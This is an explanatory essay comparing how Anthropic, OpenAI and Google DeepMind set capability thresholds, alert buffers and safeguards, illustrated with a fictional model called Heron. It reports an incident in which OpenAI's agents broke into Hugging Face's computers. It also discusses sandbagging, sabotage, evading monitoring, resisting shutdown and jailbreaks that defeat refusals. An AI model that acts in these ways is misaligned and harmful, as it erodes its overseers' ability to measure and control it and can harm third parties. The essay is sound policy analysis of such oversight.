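# Graded readiness and alert levels in frontier AI safety frameworks

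## What graded readiness means and how AI companies came to use it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of such models sets out in advance the precautions it will take as they become more dangerous. Most frameworks define levels of danger and specify the safeguards or actions required when a model reaches each level, with stricter requirements at higher levels. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

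Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set its threshold at events such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses almost the same threshold. Anthropic deals with bias, misinformation and customer privacy elsewhere.

Behind these documents lies an older and more general arrangement, graded readiness, in which an organisation decides beforehand how much precaution each degree of danger calls for and then moves its precautions up or down to match. It has five pieces:

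1. an indicator, which is whatever the organisation measures or watches;
2. a threshold, the point at which the indicator counts as a warning;
3. a required response;
4. someone with the authority to decide that the indicator has crossed the threshold and to order the response;
5. a rule for step-down, the lowering of the level or the lifting of its restrictions.

A flood plan for a river town is a simple example. The indicator is the gauge under the bridge, and the threshold is a mark three metres up. When the water reaches the mark, the council's duty officer closes the riverside road and sends out sandbags. The step-down rule is that the road reopens once the water has stayed below the mark for a full day. The plan fails differently depending on which part is missing. People would argue about the water as it rose if there were no mark, and without a step-down rule the road would stay closed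 for weeks or reopen under pressure from shopkeepers.

### The if-then idea and the first three frameworks

The AI version began as a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave its general form in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it delays deployment or even development until it does. His example is a model that could talk a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. That ability is a *capability threshold*, the point at which new safeguards are required. The developer runs *evaluations*, tests of what the model can do, to find out whether it has reached the threshold. An evaluation might be as cheap as a set of biology questions or as expensive as a laboratory trial in which volunteers, with the model as their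 adviser, work on a harmless stand-in for a pathogen.

The "then" half of the promise has to cover two weaknesses. First, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Second, the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, can be stolen. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and train the refusals away, however good they are. So the frameworks contain *deployment safeguards*, which limit how people can use a model and what they can get out of it, and *security safeguards*, which protect the weights from theft.

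Karnofsky's argument for the conditional form is partly political. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them never can support the same promise, since the sceptic expects it to require little more than running the tests. But the promise works only if companies can tell when the "if" has come true, and this has proved difficult. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic looked back over two and a half years and admitted that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds while its staff remained unsure whether they had passed them. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but the doubt left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

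In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, with first suggesting such policies. Anthropic's own policy had taken effect on 19 September that year, and the company called itself the first major AI developer to publish one. It loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level kept the safeguards of the levels below it and added more.

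Anthropic saw from the start that biosafety levels were an imperfect model for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs would cover systems that nobody had yet built. It therefore took an approach it called "building the airplane while flying it". It defined only ASL-2, the level its models were at, and ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

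OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, based on Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model may pose a risk of severe harm. Karnofsky pointed out that this first version did not match particular safeguards to particular levels, and that the company would choose them case by case. This left the required response, one of the five pieces, mostly unspecified, though Google DeepMind said it intended to specify it later.

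Anthropic takes some credit for the spread of these documents. In a footnote to the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its main internal reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. This is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the order of the publication dates, which cannot prove it. Anthropic also says that the need to comply with its own policy pushed it to build better filters for chemical and biological content, and it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The filters exist, but the explanation of why they were built comes from Anthropic itself.

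All three companies have since revised their scales. OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades in 2025 because it had not used them in running the framework. Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but lesser harms, in April 2026. Anthropic's (2026) version history had eight entries by May 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite.

### Hazard classes and alert states

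The flood warning in the river town is an *alert state*, a temporary condition that changes with events. The flame symbol on a can of paint thinner marks a *hazard class*, a lasting label for how dangerous a thing is. Both kinds of grading can have all five pieces, but step-down works differently in each. A flood warning should eventually end, while a chemical changes class only when people learn something new about it or change the classification rules.

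AI frameworks mostly classify models by hazard. Anthropic's 2023 policy is the clearest example. Strictly, an ASL was a set of safety measures, but Anthropic also allowed "ASL-3 model" to mean a model whose abilities call for ASL-3 measures. The classification depended on underlying ability, so a model that refused every question about pathogens would still belong in the higher class if a thief could undo the refusals for less than one per cent of the original training cost.

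The comparison is limited because a model, unlike paint thinner in a can, gains abilities while its developer is still making it, sometimes including ones the developer did not intend. Anthropic compared the situation to a car industry in which any new car might develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. The frameworks therefore also include duties that work like alerts.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause training if an evaluation gave a warning and the next level's security measures were not ready. Training could resume once they were ready, or once a closer look had shown that the test was too cautious. If a model had already gone past the next level during training, staff had to lock down access to its weights immediately and convene senior people, including the chief executive and the head of information security, to decide whether to delete the weights. If Anthropic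 learned that testers had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for a safety emergency.

An incident can trigger such a response, just as a test score can. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an account of its practice since then, reports that the company paused some internal training and rebuilt its research systems to cut models in training off from the live internet. The pauses are an example of graded readiness, in which precautions rise and fall with the risk, while the rebuilt systems are closer to a permanent safeguard.

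### One model from first test to release

Suppose OpenAI is training a fictional new model, Heron, under its 2025 framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework, so details may change. The sequence is still a useful example because it covers nearly all the parts of graded readiness in order.

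Heron first goes through automated tests. The testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a variant that rarely refuses, run it at its highest settings and give it the best supporting software they have. In biology, the questions cover the making of a weapon from first idea to release, including how to fix failed laboratory procedures. OpenAI's indicator is a score, fixed in advance for each test, that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. Heron exceeds the indicator in biology, and the testers write up the results in a Capabilities Report.

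When a model scores high, the report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group weighs the results alongside other information, such as how reliable the tests are, and can declare the threshold crossed or ask for more evidence. In Heron's case, it asks for more evidence, so outside biologists probe the model and a laboratory study measures how much it helps people with basic training. The group concludes that Heron could give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, which puts it at High, the lower of OpenAI's two remaining levels. A Critical rating, the upper level, would have required safeguards during development, whatever OpenAI's plans for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first real model at that level in September 2026.

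At High, OpenAI must keep Heron's weights under strong security during development and put safeguards against misuse in place before the public gets access. It can start on both before the formal finding. Its engineers list the ways the harm could happen. For example, a user might find a jailbreak, split a forbidden question into twenty innocent ones, or pose as a vaccine researcher to get special access. For each route, the engineers set a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a score it has to reach.

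All this goes into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place and is never zero. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so much depends on who decides what is sufficient. A *safety case* is a more demanding form of the same exercise, in which the developer makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer must show that the system is safe, whereas testing alone may show only that nobody has found a danger yet. OpenAI named safety cases among its new processes in November 2026.

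The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and notices that red-teamers, people hired to attack the safeguards, extracted the dangerous advice from Heron on their third day. It sends the engineers back to work, and they add a second monitor. The red-teamers try again and fail, so the group recommends release. The group can only recommend, but OpenAI's leaders, who also have a business to run, make the final decision, overseen by a board committee. Outsiders may test the model or its safeguards along the way, but under the 2025 rules OpenAI decides when a release warrants outside testing.

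OpenAI's staff may use Heron to write code and run experiments before any customer sees it. This is called *internal deployment*, and a model can do harm at this stage too, through a dishonest employee or through its own actions. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with one safety review before the model reaches staff and another before it reaches the public.

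The label stays in place after release. New techniques may bring out abilities that the testers missed, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The safeguards would normally be reduced only if something outside Heron changed. Anthropic accepted two such changes in 2023: better defences against the threat, and wider availability of the dangerous information. It explicitly refused to count information that other companies' models had made available, because each company could then use another's model to excuse its own.

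OpenAI took a different approach in 2025. If a rival releases a model with Heron's abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A careless competitor could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken Heron's safeguards, though not to the competitor's own level.

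## How the frameworks define their levels

The fictional Heron reached OpenAI's High level because it could give a novice meaningful help towards a known biological threat. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for roughly that ability, so all three companies would probably have agreed that Heron needed extra safeguards in biology. They agree less in other fields. On cyberattacks, for example, Anthropic has no level, Google DeepMind has one and OpenAI has two. The companies also differ on whether a level measures a model's ability, the harm the model is likely to cause, or the access its developer has given it.

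### Anthropic: from numbered levels to four thresholds

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, stopped using "ASL-3" for both models and safeguards. It used capability thresholds to describe models and ASL standards to describe the safeguards they needed. ASL-3 had one standard for security and another for deployment. All of Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, which meant good industry practice at the time. Two abilities could require stronger safeguards: helping people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and doing complex AI research independently.

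According to Anthropic's version history, version 2.1 in March 2025 added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, and split the AI research threshold in two. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and the new version also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. The level's name stayed the same, so anyone comparing "ASL-3" across years needs to know which version was in force.

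Version 3.0, in February 2026, stopped using the numbered levels as its main structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, has four thresholds instead:

- *Non-novel chemical or biological weapons.* The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and to use it.
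- *Novel chemical or biological weapons.* The model can take the place of the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- *Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.* The model has enough access, independence and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- *Automated research in key domains.* The model can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large and excellent research teams. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

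The threshold for non-novel weapons is close to the old ASL-3 weapons threshold, and Anthropic still calls the matching safeguards its "ASL-3 protections". The weapons thresholds no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also split its response to each threshold into two columns, for what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures on its own.

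In 2023, a model's class depended on its underlying ability. The misalignment threshold is the clearest break with that approach because it also depends on how heavily people rely on the model and what it can reach, so a model can cross it without becoming more capable. For example, if a company moves a model from tidying its website to checking its successor's training code, the damage it could do through sabotage grows from a few spoiled web pages to flaws in every later model. Anthropic has pointed out that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy. They now browse the web, run code and take long series of actions by themselves, which helps to explain why access has become part of the definition.

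Anthropic also dropped the figures for deaths and damage that had defined catastrophe in its first policy. Version 3.4 defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and has not adopted any statutory definition. It addresses laws that set specific figures, such as California's SB 53, in a separate compliance document.

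Anthropic also revised two of the four new definitions within about three months of publishing them. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified the AI research threshold, which had referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean either that AI abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic meant the first, and doubling a laboratory's productive hours would not necessarily double the speed of its results. In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel weapons.

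Under version 3, crossing a threshold also determines less than it used to. Ability or access determines whether a model crosses a threshold, but Anthropic bases its decision on its estimate of the risk. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it discusses whether its models have crossed any of the thresholds, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

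### OpenAI: from four grades to two

OpenAI's 2023 framework mixed ability with risk in a different way, since better safeguards could lower the grade that decided whether a model could be released. A model might be graded high in biology after its initial training, then medium once engineers had trained it to refuse dangerous questions.

Since version 2, released in April 2025, OpenAI has based a model's level on its ability alone, and the Safety Advisory Group judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI explained that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. Under these rules, Heron stays at High however well its filters work. This makes the label more stable and a better guide to what a thief would get by stealing the weights, but customers can no longer use it to judge how dangerous the released product is.

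Of the two remaining levels, High means that a model significantly increases the danger from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it poses a meaningful risk of opening a route with no ready precedent. For example, a model that helps more terrorists use known pathogens, as some have already tried to do, belongs at High, while one that helps an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen belongs at Critical.

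OpenAI applies these levels only to dangers that pass five tests, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

1. There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can build or adopt tests that track the ability.
3. The harm would reach the severe threshold.
4. Nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

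Three fields passed: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Some others became *research categories*, which OpenAI studies but does not grade. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and *sandbagging*, which is deliberately doing badly in a safety test. Under the second test, a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure cannot have a level, however serious it might be. A model could therefore be very good at hiding its abilities and still have no High or Critical rating for it. As a partial remedy, a finding of this kind changes how OpenAI must test the model or defend its safeguards in the graded fields.

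OpenAI's framework graded persuasion in 2023 but later dropped the category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, because a problem may need a social response and still require work from the company. He pointed out that the 2023 version had a Critical level for a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. He also put OpenAI's argument to its model o3, whose output described it as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. That output is weak evidence. The old Critical level is a stronger objection, because a model that persuasive could surely do severe harm, whatever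 one thinks of milder forms of persuasion.

Even if OpenAI's staff did not need the Low and Medium levels, outsiders could use them to see how far a model's capabilities had advanced. With only High and Critical left, the levels no longer distinguish a model just short of High from one far below it.

### Risk tiers for European and Californian law

In May 2026, OpenAI reintroduced a lower level in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code covers *systemic risks*, large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, and OpenAI grades these in three *risk tiers*. OpenAI (2026) stressed at publication that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the company now uses two scales at once.

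The two sets of levels overlap heavily. In cyber offence and in weapons, Tier 2 repeats most of the wording of High, and Tier 3 repeats that of Critical almost exactly. Tier 1 covers what Low and Medium used to cover. In cyber offence, it ranges from publicly available help to material technical help with a live operation, as long as the methods are known. A model that explains a published software flaw and one that helps criminals keep a real attack going could therefore both be in Tier 1.

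The subjects differ more than the wording. OpenAI has tiers for loss of control, though it calls most of them exploratory. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At Tier 2, the model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. Persuasion is included again, now called harmful manipulation, but it has no tiers. OpenAI thinks monitoring how people use a model after release is a better defence against manipulation than testing it beforehand.

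The definition of serious harm also differs between the documents. In the governance framework, systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher, yet the abilities that define the top two tiers in weapons and cyber offence are nearly the same. This suggests that the descriptions of ability mostly determine where a level begins, while the figures indicate the kind of disaster OpenAI has in mind.

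### Google DeepMind: critical and tracked levels

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), Google defines a Critical Capability Level by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimum abilities it would need for each path. A model that lacks those abilities should not be able to contribute much to the harm, and Google treats its risk as acceptable without further argument.

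Google defines five CCLs. Three concern misuse: one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for cyberattacks and one, still exploratory, for harmful manipulation. The other two concern AI research, and one of these depends on whether a model has already substantially accelerated AI progress. All five names end in "level 1", as in "Cyber uplift level 1", which allows for a level 2, but Google has not yet written one.

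Google's critical capability level for weapons applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in Google's reference scenarios, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google's scale therefore measures ability, but its definition of that ability includes an estimate of harm. Testers can check whether a model explains a laboratory procedure correctly, but deciding whether it has reached the level also requires estimating how many people would try to use the advice and what would happen if they did.

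The main addition in version 3.1 is two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), to which Google applies safeguards in proportion to the lesser harm. The weapons TCL covers a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe results. This would presumably include a chemical attack that killed dozens of people but not an epidemic, though Google doesn't quantify "significant" or "severe". The other TCL covers *situational awareness*, a model's ability to discover and use facts about where it is running, and *stealth*, its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

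Version 3.0, published as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), gave misalignment its own set of CCLs, but only as illustrations, and attached no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 puts misalignment in the same category as AI research, and its entry point is a TCL. Although a TCL is nominally the lower kind of level, the new version requires more in practice. Google must now periodically assess the remaining risk for any model at that level, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company.

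### One cyber model, several labels

The table sets the four current scales beside each other, with their cyber definitions in the last column.

| Framework | Levels | What moves a model up | Cyber definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Four thresholds, no numbered scale | Ability; for misalignment, also reliance and access | None |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | CCLs for severe harm, TCLs for significant harm | Ability, often defined through expected harm | One CCL: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
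| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | High and Critical | Ability before safeguards | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: independently exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tiers 1 to 3 | Mainly ability | Tier 1: help with known methods. Tiers 2 and 3: close to High and Critical |

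Suppose Heron's makers discover that it can also break into computer networks. It can breach a thousand medium-sized companies in a week without human help, but it can't breach a bank or a power grid.

OpenAI would probably rate Heron High. A model can reach that level by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. Heron removes a bottleneck, the shortage of skilled attackers, but it is debatable whether a furniture company with a part-time IT manager is a reasonably hardened target.

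Google would have to estimate the damage. If defenders could use similar models to quickly find and fix the same flaws, the extra harm might stay well below severe. Heron would then have no cyber label, because Google has no TCL for cyberattacks. If defenders were slow, Heron could reach the CCL with the same test scores.

Google's phrase "at severe scale" can be read in two ways, even when everyone agrees on the numbers. If Heron raised the yearly chance of a $500 billion attack from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the additional expected harm would be 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion a year. That may be too little if the phrase refers to additional expected harm. If it refers to the attack itself, Heron would have doubled the chance of a severe attack and may well have reached the threshold.

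Anthropic would have no cyber threshold to apply. It could still restrict hacking under its usage policy, which covers non-catastrophic harms, and Heron might cross the misalignment threshold if it also had sensitive access and a capacity for subterfuge. But Heron's cyber level would be High at OpenAI, either a CCL or no level at Google, and no level at Anthropic.

The mismatch affects real models too. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) stated that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Google's scale has a single cyber CCL, so it would put two such models in the same class if both had crossed it, even though OpenAI treats the difference between them as a reason for safeguards during development.

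The companies also measure from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Google compares misuse with a world that has no generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because models improve in small steps. If each model were compared only with the last, ten releases could take a novice from a vague idea to a working weapon without any one of them seeming to make much difference. The three baselines are close enough that the choice between them would rarely change a rating today, but a model that only matched the best systems of 2023 would add nothing on Anthropic's measure and might add something on the other two.

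### The dispute over vague thresholds

Many of these definitions depend on words such as "meaningful", "significantly", "reasonably" and "severe". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the same version, acknowledged that the new structure was more sensible and that OpenAI was thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work.

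The commentary also raised a moderate worry about where the thresholds lie, especially in cybersecurity. This is the only field in which a High rating by itself requires safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use. If OpenAI judges that a model's targets were not quite "reasonably hardened", it can avoid both the High rating and this requirement.

The companies acknowledge that judgement plays a large part. Google says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then make it safe. It therefore asks for a strong argument that a system is safe, and leaves open how the developer makes that argument. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very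 different ideas of a good argument. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, and it hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time.

Anthropic's record offers evidence both for and against precise rules. Its 2023 policy required evaluations at least every three months, and in October 2024 the company admitted that its latest round had been three days late. The delay did little harm, but outsiders can see exactly how Anthropic broke its commitment, which would be hard with a promise to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

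Anthropic's policy also called for tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic later reported that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods and had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. In at least one field, nobody had designed the tests to establish the margin.

Vague thresholds cause the most trouble when a model is close to crossing one. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated AI research. It also said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was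 a sensible way to handle the doubt, but Anthropic could have chosen a weaker one.

The lack of good measurements is a fair reason not to invent numbers, but a weaker reason to leave the judgement to the company that wants to release the model. A court can apply a word like "reasonable" because the judge has no stake in the result and earlier cases narrow the word's meaning. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. A vague threshold can bind a company only if someone independent can say that the company has misread it.

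OpenAI has since proposed a series of shared capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want developers to prove that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

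Perplexity would remove the argument over words like "meaningful", but the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek technology press. They also miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model much more capable without changing how well it predicts text. The figures that OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Even a perfectly comparable score would measure general ability, and somebody would still have to judge how much a model with that score could help a novice with a pathogen.

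## How a company detects that a model is nearing a level

Developers start with quick tests that resemble the dangerous task, and move to slower and more expensive ones when the results worry them. They work this way because nobody can directly measure how much a model would add to the harm that real attackers do, and the closest substitute, a laboratory trial with volunteers, takes months. They also need warning before a model reaches a level, because safeguards take time to build.

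### From a cheap screen to a decision

Suppose Heron were Google's model, already on sale, and the engineers had just finished a new version. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google would begin with a quick screen called a *material capability change assessment*. Staff look at the new version's origins, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the danger tests. Google does a full assessment if the version is meaningfully more capable and it believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A sudden improvement in finding software flaws would probably qualify, unlike an improvement in writing poetry.

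A brand-new frontier model gets the full assessment before its first external release, regardless of what the screen would show. Google allows one exception. A small release, such as a trial with a few trusted testers, can go ahead without this assessment if the company's reviewers would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a level.

The full assessment consists mainly of *early warning evaluations*, tests built around particular routes to harm. The testers give Heron extra computing time and *scaffolding*, software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, because an attacker would do the same. They compare the results with an *alert threshold*, which Google sets far enough below the CCL to flag a model that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The gap between the threshold and the CCL is the *safety buffer*. Expert opinion can count towards an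 alert as well as test scores.

If Heron reaches the alert threshold, experts from Google, and from outside where needed, judge how close it is to the CCL and how much risk it poses. Google draws on their findings to form a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if the experts find that Heron is still far from the CCL and its risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test turns out to have been too easy, but it is also the simplest way to stop an alert, and the framework does not require Google to publish either the old threshold or the new one.

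Google says it manages risk throughout development, but its only fixed deadline for a full assessment is a model's first external release. A model used only by Google's own staff has no such deadline, even though it could be speeding up AI research for months.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, version 2.1 from March 2025, required the company to run a comprehensive assessment when a model passed either of two numerical thresholds. The first was a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power, using methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. The second was six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect.

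The comprehensive assessment was supposed to finish within about a month. Anthropic had to map the likely routes to harm, run tests, show that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of the model than its testers had, and forecast how far the scores would rise before the next round. If a model fell just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than a fourfold increase before the next check.

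Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in its 2026 rewrite. Under version 3.4, it relies on its regular Risk Reports and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. For internal models, the deadline is 30 days after it determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This covers internal use more explicitly than Google's deadline does. But an outsider with the right data could have checked the fourfold trigger, while "significantly more capable" is a matter of judgement.

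### How large the safety buffer has to be

Suppose that the ability of a company's models doubles every *d* months, that full assessments come every *T* months, and that safeguards take *L* months to build. The worst case is a model that scores just under the alert threshold on the day of the test. Nothing happens for *T* months. The next assessment then raises the alarm, and the engineers need another *L* months. By the time the safeguards are ready, ability has grown by a factor of

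2^((T + L)/d).

The alert threshold has to be far enough below the capability threshold to allow for growth in ability before the next assessment and while safeguards are being built. With an assessment every six months and three months to build safeguards, that is nine months of growth. If ability doubles every seven months, the buffer has to be a factor of 2^(9/7), or about 2.4. If it doubles every four months, the factor is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, so the alert has to trigger when models have only about a fifth of the dangerous ability.

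A company can shrink the buffer by cutting either delay. With monthly tests and safeguards that take a month to install, the factor in the four-month case falls to 1.4. A company that stops development and internal use as soon as the alarm goes off needs no allowance for *L*, which reduces the original 4.8 to 2.8. Google describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than its CCLs. Such a small margin makes sense if Google tests often or has safeguards ready, but the framework gives no interval between assessments, so outsiders cannot check whether the margin is wide enough.

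The advantage of Anthropic's old fourfold trigger over a calendar was that the company would have tested more often as progress sped up, without anyone having to notice the change and rewrite the schedule. If effective compute doubled every four months, it would grow 2.8 times in six months, so the six-month rule would trigger the next test. If it doubled every two months, it would grow fourfold in four months, and the fourfold rule would trigger the test then. Google leaves that adjustment to its staff, who may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate.

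The formula works only on a scale where values can keep doubling, such as the length of a task that a model can complete. A test score of 60 per cent cannot double, and half of a "meaningful" amount of help to a novice is hard to define. A company would have to convert such a threshold into something it can count, and the conversion might add more error than the formula removes.

Growth rates are also uncertain, and recent evidence suggests that they have changed. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

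If each point on that index stands for the same proportional gain in ability, a seven-month doubling time would have fallen to about 3.7 months. A nine-month delay would then require a buffer of a factor of 5.4. Across METR's interval, the required buffer would range from 3.8 to 12, because it depends exponentially on the growth rate. On the central estimate, a company that had set its alert threshold before the change, using the seven-month figure, would have less than half the buffer it needed.

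The formula also assumes that growth is smooth and that *d* stays constant. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and saw no significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, so *d* could keep falling. Ability might also jump. In October 2024, Anthropic considered its rough forecasts adequate because ability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that it might later need numerical predictions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists sudden change with scale as a limitation of its misalignment analysis.

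Progress at Anthropic can look like a single jump or a steady acceleration, depending on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. A steady acceleration is less of a threat to the buffer because the company can respond by testing more often, whereas a fivefold jump between two assessments would use up the whole buffer before the next test.

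### Acting before the answer is certain

A company will often have to decide whether to act while the evidence is unclear, however well it places its alert threshold. Weather forecasters have a rule for this kind of decision, called the cost-loss rule. For example, a fruit grower should heat the orchard when the probability of frost is higher than the cost of heating divided by the loss that heating would avert.

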